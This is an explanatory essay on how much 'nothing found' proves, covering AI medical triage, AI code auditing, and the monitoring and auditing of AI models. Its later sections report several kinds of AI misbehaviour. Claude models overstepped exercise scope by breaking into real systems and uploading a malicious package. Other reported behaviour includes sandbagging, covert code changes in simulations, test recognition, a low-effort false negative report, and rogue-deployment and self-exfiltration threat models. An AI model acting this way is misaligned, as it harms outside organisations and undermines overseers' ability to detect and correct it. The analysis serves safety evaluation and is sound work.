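When a chatbot advises someone to see a doctor within two days, it implies that the person does not need emergency care now. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives such advice directly to the public. Within weeks, about 40 million people a day were using it for health questions, according to OpenAI figures in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

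For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 patient scenarios and gave the chatbot 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. In each of the 960 interactions, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. It chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%).

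Media around the world reported that figure, but it rests on very few cases. The 64 responses came from four scenarios, each about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot made no such error in 128 responses.

The chatbot's error in the asthma case is more informative than the error rate, because the chatbot detected the danger and still gave a negative report. It noted a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but discounted the sign because the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and the patient could still speak in full sentences.

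Normal results may have had a similar effect even when they were irrelevant. Normal blood tests, for example, are not evidence that someone is safe from suicide. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis helpline. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood tests.

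A reply in March 2026 argued that the test's format was responsible for the failures. The original researchers had made the chatbot answer with a letter from A to D, told it to use only the information in the message and forbidden clarifying questions. For the revised version of the reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) first tested five general-purpose models on an asthma case of their own. Three of the models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of trials when they had to pick a letter, but in every trial when they could answer in their own words.

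The effect reversed with the original scenarios. The team ran six models on the four emergency scenarios and varied the wording and the form of the answer.

| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 21% |

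Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their general claim that natural conversation restores performance. Their narrower conclusion, that the measured miss rate depends heavily on the format, is well supported. All the free-text answers that counted as errors fell one level short, and many were conditional. For suspected ketoacidosis, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. Two AI judges scored only the main recommendation, so this counted as a missed emergency. Such an answer leaves the patient to finish the assessment, which is reasonable for someone who has a meter and is thinking clearly but riskier for someone who is becoming confused.

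The physician who audited some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma case clearly required the emergency department. The reply did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the team's region, so it cannot rule out missed emergencies with that product. Together, the two studies show that chatbots can identify a warning sign and then discount it, but the 52% is not an estimate of the share of emergencies they miss in everyday use.

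More recent models still make such errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 of 50 high-risk cases too low, Gemini 3.5 Flash rated 8 too low, and Grok 4.1 rated 11 too low.

In psychiatry, the same kind of error was rarer. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave 15 models 112 invented cases, each in a single message containing everything needed to judge its urgency. The models underrated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). In 97% of their 786 errors, they recommended more urgent care than the case required. The models that missed the fewest emergencies tended to raise the most false alarms, as one would expect if they differ mainly in where they set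 the threshold for urgency.

The models' reasons for the 23 misses resemble the asthma case. The models often recognised that the patient was deteriorating badly but chose a less urgent level, because they treated the absence of active suicidal intent, current violence or another classic sign of an emergency as evidence against other dangers.

The models gave a "high" confidence rating to all 23 wrong answers, but they also gave it in 95.6% of all cases. Even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, all 23 errors would carry a high rating about a third of the time, so this result does not show that the ratings were unusually high for wrong answers. The rating contains almost no information, and a user who relied on it to decide whether to get a second opinion would have had no warning in any of the 23 cases.

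## How much does "no vulnerabilities found" show?

Testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra told a conference in 1969. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Any practical test covers a tiny fraction of those pairs, so it can miss a bug that only the others would trigger.

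Passing a test is still evidence. If a program handles 3,000 randomly chosen inputs correctly, then by the rule of three we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 0.1% of such inputs, which may be good enough for ordinary use. The same result is much weaker evidence that the program has no vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker can exploit, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. If only one input in a trillion triggers a flaw, random tests will almost never hit it, but an attacker who has read the code can send that input.

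### What a proof can establish

Formal verification avoids Dijkstra's limit by proving from a program's code that a stated property holds for every input the proof covers. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led by the US standards agency NIST, cites one vendor's proofs that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries cannot crash. The vendor produced these proofs with the help of language models. They give a far stronger negative finding than any test could, but they cover only inputs up to a limited size, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers or leak passwords.

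A proof can also be correct but cover a property that isn't enough to make the code secure. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) describes a sign-in function that returned the same error for an unknown email address as for a wrong password, so that attackers could not find out who had an account. However, the function did a slow calculation on the password only if the account existed, so the response time could reveal whether it did. A proof that the two error messages were identical would have been valid, but the function would still have been vulnerable.

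Lbath and colleagues add that verified systems have failed mostly at unverified interfaces, where proven code meets unproven code. AI may make proofs much easier to produce, but someone still has to state the right properties to prove. Most software has no proofs, and its developers rely on tests and audits.

### What a clean audit leaves open

An AI auditor may report nothing because it never examined the code. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching open-source software, without human help, for flaws that the organisers had planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) went through the logs in *SoK* and found that the winning system had silently failed on every task from one project, which contained seven planted flaws. The system kept sending signals that it was running, but did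 nothing else on those tasks.

Other systems failed more visibly. Wireshark, a network traffic inspector, took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably crashed the second- and third-place systems. Another team's system ran out of memory after producing more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

An auditor can also read all the code and still miss a flaw of a type it does not look for. According to Lbath and colleagues, developers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs that the tool RepoAudit reported in 2025. When Liu and Böhme ran RepoAudit on 50 recent vulnerabilities, it found one. The tool looks for only three kinds of memory error in four programming languages, and only two of the 50 cases fell within that scope. The bugs it reports deserve a lot of trust, but when it reports none, that is almost no evidence that the code is free of flaws like the other 48.

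A system sometimes finds a flaw but discards it. One planted flaw in the DARPA final crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but some competing systems ran theirs once, got no crash and discarded a correct finding.

Finally, the same model can give different answers about the same code. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) describes an early experiment that measured this with OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken. Heelan gave o3 the same 3,300 lines of the Linux kernel's file-sharing code 100 times. The code contained a vulnerability that Heelan had already found by hand, and the instructions told o3 to prefer reporting nothing to reporting a false positive.

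The model found the flaw in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that there was no bug. Heelan counts the other 28 reports as false positives (the published figures add up to 102, so one of them must be slightly off). Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none.

Heelan did not run o3 on a repaired version of the code, so we don't know exactly how much its "no bug" reports show. If o3 had also raised false alarms in 28% of runs on repaired code, it would have reported no bug in the other 72%. The likelihood ratio of a clean report would then be 0.66/0.72, or about 0.92. Someone who thought a flaw was 50% likely before a clean report would still think it 48% likely afterwards.

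Repeated runs would have helped a lot in this case. If each run has an independent 8% chance of finding the flaw, 36 runs have a 95% chance of finding it at least once, though they would also produce about ten false reports to sort through. But when Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of the same software, it found the flaw in only 1 run of 100. At that rate, reaching 95% would take about 300 runs. A clean report can therefore be weaker evidence when the auditor is given more code to search.

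The larger search found a second vulnerability that Heelan had missed when he audited the code by hand. It also made him realise that the fix proposed for the first flaw was inadequate. An expert's clean report can also miss vulnerabilities, but people rarely audit the same code 100 times to measure how often this happens.

### How many known flaws do AI auditors find?

The seven systems in the DARPA final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, up from 37% at the semifinals a year earlier. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) originally gave the total as 70, which would have made the detection rate 77%, but an editor's note later corrected it. The total number of flaws, which is needed to calculate a miss rate, can be hard to get right even when the organisers plant them.

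| Test | Auditor | Known flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA final, 2025 | Seven systems combined | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| The same flaws, in a laboratory | Fuzzing alone | 34 of 63 (54%) |
| Recent real vulnerabilities, 2026 | Creed | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| | Model with reasoning switched on | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| | VulTrial, a team of four agents | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| | RepoAudit | 1 of 50 (2%) |

The 86% is the share of planted flaws that at least one of seven systems found, so a customer who bought one of them should expect less. The flaws were not especially hard to find. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes, found more than half of them when Zhang and colleagues ran it under ideal conditions. The competing systems missed some of the flaws that fuzzing found, mainly because of engineering failures like the ones above, which a customer would also face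 in real use.

The teams also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Neither number is enough to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many real vulnerabilities there were.

Liu and Böhme used real vulnerabilities that had become public between September 2025 and March 2026, rather than planted ones. Their own method, Creed, has a language model work out what the developer was assuming at each step and when that assumption could fail. All the methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was no longer among the strongest models by the time of the study, so the best systems now may well find more. But Creed had an easier task than an auditor of a whole codebase, because it was given the one function that contained the vulnerability.

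Creed reported at least one problem in all 50 functions, including the 11 where it missed the known vulnerability. Many of the other problems were real, and in 14 cases the first one listed was a vulnerability the team had not been looking for. But even a long list of findings doesn't show that nothing was missed. A developer who fixed everything Creed listed and then declared the code safe would have left the known vulnerability in more than a fifth of the functions.

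Shortening the list of findings makes this worse. When Liu and Böhme passed Creed's findings to VulTrial's other agents, which debate findings and discard the weak ones, findings per known vulnerability fell from 7.9 to 2.8, and the share of known vulnerabilities found fell from 78% to 36%. This is the usual trade-off between false alarms and misses, but a reader of the shorter list can't see what the agents removed.

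The value of a "no vulnerabilities found" result also depends on how much the auditor can see. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested eight models on five applications. When the models had to probe an application from outside, without seeing its code, they covered little of it unless they were given a method to follow. When they could see the code, they raised many false alarms.

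Most of the published evidence on the strongest models concerns the vulnerabilities they report. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, some of them in code that experts had examined for years. No comparable figure exists for the vulnerabilities it missed in that code. Lbath and colleagues rated systems by the share of reported findings that held up because people can check every finding, whereas the misses in real software are unknown. A model may therefore rate as an expert by this measure without anyone knowing how reliable it is when it reports no vulnerabilities.

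### When the auditor relies on another tool

An AI auditor often starts from the output of another program, which may include assurances such as "the code checks this index before using it". In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when such assurances are wrong. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with one version containing a known vulnerability and one that developers had fixed. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits, each meant to end in a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe".

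For some vulnerable functions, the team gave the model a note falsely assuring it that the missing safety check was there, and for some fixed functions, a note falsely warning that the check was missing. A careful reader could disprove either note by reading the function. The team compared each false note with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of a note being wrong from the effect of having notes at all.

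These are the results for the first four configurations. Each cell gives the figure with true notes, then the figure with false notes.

| Model | Vulnerable functions caught (false assurances) | Fixed functions cleared (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| DeepSeek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
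| Qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

False alarms did no measurable harm and helped two models. A model given a note that a check was missing usually searched for the check, found it and cleared the function. False assurances were more dangerous. DeepSeek-chat would miss 25 of every 100 vulnerable functions with true notes and 36 with false assurances.

Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven more models, with a hypothesis fixed in advance. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

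Accuracy alone can hide this effect. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable will catch most vulnerabilities whatever the notes claim, and a false alarm can hardly push it further. The team therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = (rise in "safe" verdicts after false assurances) − (rise in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms)

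Both rises are measured relative to true notes. The result would be zero if a model followed both kinds of false note equally. Across the seven new models, the result averaged 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 24. False assurances led to more "safe" verdicts, while false alarms led to slightly fewer "vulnerable" ones.

The models' written answers show the same pattern. DeepSeek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances, and Kimi-K3 disputed 61% and 24%. Qwen-plus was an exception, disputing 36% of false alarms and 45% of false assurances.

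One possible explanation is that an assurance is harder to disprove than an alarm, because a model can refute an alarm by finding a check that exists, but to refute an assurance it has to establish that there is none. This seems to explain only a small part of the difference. When the team asked DeepSeek-chat to verify each claim in a separate call, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could usually tell that an assurance was false, but during an audit it often did not try to verify it. People show much the same complacency when they look less carefully after a machine has found nothing.

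#### What helped the auditors

Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims at first raised detection under false assurances by 18 points. On a fresh set of functions, the gain was only 7 or 8 points and could have been chance. Removing all assurances didn't help either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

Verifying every claim in a separate call, then showing the auditor which ones the code contradicted, worked better. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised DeepSeek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not lower it when the notes were true. Qwen-plus gained 6 points, which was not statistically significant. In earlier trials, deleting the refuted claims without mentioning them helped less than showing them, perhaps because an explicit contradiction prompts the auditor to check that part of the code.

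In a small pilot on 30 pairs, DeepSeek-chat judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and in 11 with them. When the team presented the same notes as a checklist, the number fell to five or six, because the model was more likely to answer "safe" after working through the list. Fact-by-fact checking worked better for clinical notes, but a code auditor's checklist may leave out the flaw. The pilot tested one model on very few cases, so it is a reason for caution about checklists in code audits, not a reliable measure of their effect.

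The 19-point loss may not be typical. When Liu and Gao combined their sets of functions, the loss was 8 points for each of the two models they tested most widely. They also wrote the false notes themselves, used short functions in isolation, and ran most models without reasoning. Stronger models with access to a whole codebase might check more. Still, if one tool's all-clear feeds into another tool's audit, someone should verify it first, because the second tool may not.

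### Why a clean report ages

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate in a NIST competition for new standards and survived two rounds of expert review over two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography, then found a serious attack in about 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing.

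The attack halves the effective key strength. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which removes much of its appeal. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that HAWK's team withdrew the scheme from the competition. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and Wetmore, who writes for the security company Entrust, considers the outcome good news because the review process exists to find such weaknesses before anyone depends on a scheme.

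HAWK's mathematics had not changed during those two years. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain kind of symmetry would allow an attack, but they had not established whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK. The experts' negative finding was therefore accurate about their own search, but it became obsolete when a searcher with different abilities came along.

The search also nearly produced a false all-clear. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and two investigated the crucial idea. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other made it work. If Anthropic had run only the first copy, it might have reported finding no vulnerabilities in HAWK.

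Anthropic did get a misleading negative report in its next project, on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Researchers often study weakened versions of AES, and the team asked Claude to improve on the best known attacks on these. Claude made little effort at first and wrote that "it found nothing because there's nothing easy to find". The team sent several messages urging it to look for new ideas, and it then found an attack on a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack does not affect the full cipher. The first report reflected the model's assumption that such a well-studied cipher had nothing left to find, and a reader who assumed the same would have had no reason to question the report.

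Ordinary software shows the same ageing on a larger scale. Lbath and colleagues studied severe bugs that had been in code for at least ten years. In software where the age of the bugs is known, people reported 6 to 11 times as many of these per month from July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of the increase follows a general surge in reported vulnerabilities, and few records name the tool that found them, so the share due to AI is uncertain. But each of these bugs had survived at least a decade of whatever tests and audits the code received.

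A clean report could also, in principle, become easier to believe as code ages, if each round of audits removes some flaws and developers add few new ones. Researchers saw flaws decline in this way in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers audited it for years, but found no clear decline in other mature software. Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that the old bugs are running out.

A clean report from a powerful model also loses value as attackers get models that are just as good. In the NIST-led review, openly downloadable systems matched the accuracy of the first expert-level bug finders after about 14 months, and benchmarks suggest a gap of about 8 months. A company that audits its code with the best available model may therefore have a lead of roughly a year over attackers. After that, attackers can run a stronger search than the audit did, even if the code hasn't changed.

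### The cost of reporting too much

If AI auditors report anything suspicious to avoid these misses, they can overwhelm open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, with false reports. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) recounts that curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, closed its bug bounty, a programme that paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%. At that rate, maintainers read more than 20 reports for each confirmed one. In March 2026, the company HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty because AI had increased submissions beyond what its reviewers could handle.

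The quality of reports has since improved, at least at curl, whose maintainer described a high volume of good reports in 2026. But correct reports take work too. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed only 165 of the 3,216 problems that Anthropic had sent them directly, according to Lbath and colleagues, and 464 of the 1,871 that a security firm had reviewed first. A project that already has hundreds of reported problems to fix gains little if an auditor lowers its threshold to find a few more.

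Agarwal has AI agents try to disprove each finding before anyone sends it to maintainers. Across seven projects, the agents rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. The remaining findings led to several confirmed vulnerabilities, so the filter saved maintainers a lot of reading.

More than 80 agents, including ten assigned to review the finding, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a vulnerability that did not exist. Another instance then disproved the finding by compiling the software and running a test. In a different project, the agents unanimously rejected a finding that turned out to be a real vulnerability. Agreement among agents is weak evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Agarwal cites research in which pairs of language models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

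How much a clean report shows matters for proposals to let AI approve code on its own. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers for most changes because people read code slowly, often miss deep errors, and tend to approve hundreds of plausible AI-written lines without real scrutiny. This criticism is reasonable, and it means the alternative to an AI's clean report may be one from a tired colleague. Monperrus concedes that a model may silently approve a change that a person would have questioned, and proposes requiring several independent agents to agree and training them to answer "I don't know".

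Requiring all the agents to agree makes approval harder to get, since any one of them can block a change, but it also increases false alarms. If five agents each independently object to 10% of harmless changes, together they will block 41% of them. The developers must then either investigate all those objections or start ignoring them. A flaw that none of the five agents can recognise will still get through.

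## What does it show when monitors and audits find no misbehaviour in an AI system?

AI developers search their own models for misbehaviour, such as sabotaging code, deceiving users or breaking into computers without permission. While a model works, a monitor reads its actions and often the reasoning it writes out before acting (its chain of thought). The monitor either blocks a dangerous step or flags it for later review. In an alignment audit, usually before release, testers put the model in invented situations and look for signs that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits that stress-test the model.

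If monitors and audits all find nothing serious, the model may be safe, or the search may have been too weak to find a problem. In 2026, Anthropic discovered a problem that its audits had missed.

### Break-ins that the audits did not predict

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security vendor's database.

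In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic writes that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its auditors had never tried a security exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within the permitted scope. When Anthropic built one afterwards, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, three runs would have had a more than 99% chance of exposing the behaviour. The audits missed it because nobody had thought of the scenario, and running the existing tests a thousand more times might not have helped.

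The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw similar behaviour when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic also undercounted its own incidents at first. It searched about 141,000 transcripts (the records of what a model did in each run) and found three incidents. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them.

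Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass filtered out the 98% that showed no signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the remaining 9.2 million. The search found the same four incidents and no others as bad or worse.

This search is much better evidence than the first, mainly because it covered much more. The four known incidents also serve as test cases, and the search found all of them. But that result is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 40%, in which case the search would have missed about six others. The four were also probably easier to find than an unknown incident, because the staff who designed the search already knew about them and all four came from exercises built by the same outside company. Finally, a first pass that looks for internet access provides little evidence about misbehaviour inside a closed system.

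### Why a clean result is hard to check

To measure a monitor's miss rate, a developer needs many real cases, and severe ones are rare. Before releasing a model, OpenAI simulates conversations to estimate how it will behave, and reported in June 2026 that it could estimate rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages. If people send a model a billion messages a day, a behaviour slightly too rare for this method to measure could still occur almost 5,000 times a day.

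Even with a full transcript, experts may disagree about whether it contains misbehaviour. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By the later assessment, it had concluded that the same transcripts showed two forms of misalignment: recklessness, and reading the evidence in a way that justified carrying on.

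Several experiments changed Anthropic's mind. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident with evidence edited to make the simulation less plausible. The model acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown single outputs from the incident without the history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. The same monitor would have received a different score if tested against the July verdict rather than the later one.

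Developers can create more cases artificially, but these may not resemble real ones. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put models in simulated high-stakes jobs, and some of the models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Each example proves that a model can misbehave in at least one setting. If a model behaves well in all of these simulations, we learn much less about how it would behave in a real company.

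The model may also recognise that it is in a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would pass an audit and then misbehave in use. In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and mainly disagreed about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. METR thought test recognition might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

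Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so they might be more careful with real systems, but they might also mistake a real system for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 did. An auditor therefore can't correct for test recognition just by assuming that models behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

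### When a model fails to show a capability

Some audits test what a model could do if it tried, such as design a weapon or carry out AI research without help. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. When Claude worked on the AES cipher, for example, it found its faster attack only after the team urged it to keep looking, so testers who stopped at its first answer would have underestimated it.

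A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models, some of them trained to hide their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration restored its full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging.

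Tests can also be too easy to set an upper limit on a model's capabilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not put an upper bound on its capabilities from these results. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in an open-ended research task, and Anthropic had shared a little further evidence. These observed weaknesses support that judgement better than a failure to find a strength would have, but they do not show how long the weaknesses will last.

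A negative finding about capabilities can come from a missing answer. Anthropic surveyed staff about how they used its models, and used the results in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. The error was small, but METR also objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

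METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence about a public model, since many people would try to automate these fields and would want to announce it if they succeeded. It is weaker evidence about a model that only its developer can use.

### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

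Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's argument in unusual detail. It covers models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. One risk it assesses is that a model might use its access inside an organisation to cause a future catastrophe, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rated this risk low, up from "very low" in the previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

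The argument has eight claims.

| Claim | In plain words |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models probably cannot hide serious misbehaviour from Anthropic's checks. |
| 2 | The misbehaviour already seen has a low expected harm. |
| 3 | A severe, unknown flaw that shows up across most situations is very unlikely. |
| 4 | Severe, unknown flaws that appear only in certain situations have a low expected harm. |
| 5 | Anthropic would probably limit the catastrophic harm from known or situation-specific flaws. |
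| 6 | It would be somewhat likely to do the same for an unknown, widespread flaw. |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen. |
| 8 | The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low. |

The conclusion depends most on Claim 1, which is about detection power. If the models can't hide severe misbehaviour, the checks would probably have found it, so finding none is evidence that there is none. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a severe hidden flaw, and that the checks never raise a false alarm. If the checks would reveal such a flaw 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If the model can usually hide the flaw, so that the checks would reveal it only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4.5%.

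Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3: earlier models showed no such flaw, deliberately misaligned training has not produced subtle flaws that would be likely to arise by accident, the normal training process is somewhat unlikely to create one, and the alignment assessment found none. The first and last reasons depend directly on Claim 1, because a flaw that the checks cannot detect would have gone undetected in earlier models too.

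For Claim 5, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, that many of them would happen where monitors are running, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then act. This is a sensible argument for behaviour that recurs. A monitor that catches only a fifth of attempts has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts. But it has only a 20% chance of catching a single attempt, and no chance if the attempt happens where no monitor is running. Anthropic therefore argues separately about harm that it could not undo, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company's control, because one successful attempt may be enough to cause it.

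Claim 7 concerns whether Anthropic has considered every route to catastrophe. It considered eight, including sabotaged safety research, hidden backdoors in code and interference with government decisions. It has arguments about each, but its case that the list is complete rests on having thought hard and found no others. That is a reasonable start, but the security incidents happened because Anthropic's auditors had not thought of a particular scenario.

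Those incidents support the argument in one respect. Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done, so they are not examples of the covert behaviour that Claim 1 says is unlikely. But the January incident still went unnoticed for about seven months. A problem can stay hidden simply because nobody looks at the right transcripts. The blog post on the risk report mentions that Anthropic disclosed a similar failure, a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks that had lasted eleven months before anyone noticed.

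Anthropic acknowledges most of these weaknesses. Its list of limitations includes the possibilities that models are better at hiding and recognise tests more often than it believes, that flaws limited to certain situations are harder to find and more harmful, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies appear suddenly as models grow.

### Why METR agreed with the rating but not the argument

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that argument in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Having seen examples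 that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also had a lower opinion of its monitoring than they would have had from the public evidence alone.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

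The distinction between a low risk and a well-supported claim of low risk matters for the next model, even when both sides agree on the current rating. If the risk is low because the checks would reveal a dangerous flaw, a clean result for a stronger model is reassuring as long as the checks improve too. But if the risk is low because the model could not do much damage, a clean result becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

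By November, METR had doubts about how long limited capability would remain a good argument. METR had much more access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low in this area too, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

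Reviewers had similar disagreements with Anthropic's first report of this kind. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 very low but not negligible. METR and an internal review team both endorsed the rating but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these criticisms. Still, a reader who saw only that METR had agreed each time would think the evidence was much stronger than it was.

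METR has also sometimes treated a lack of reported incidents as evidence. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, it said its confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Nobody then knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during an exercise in January. METR's statement was still accurate, because the incident involved an earlier version and did not happen in public use. But the incident shows that serious misbehaviour can go undetected for months.

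### How METR treats behaviour it has not seen

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took a different approach to negative evidence. It assessed the risk that AI agents used internally by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether the agents had the means to start one, a motive to try, and the opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards.

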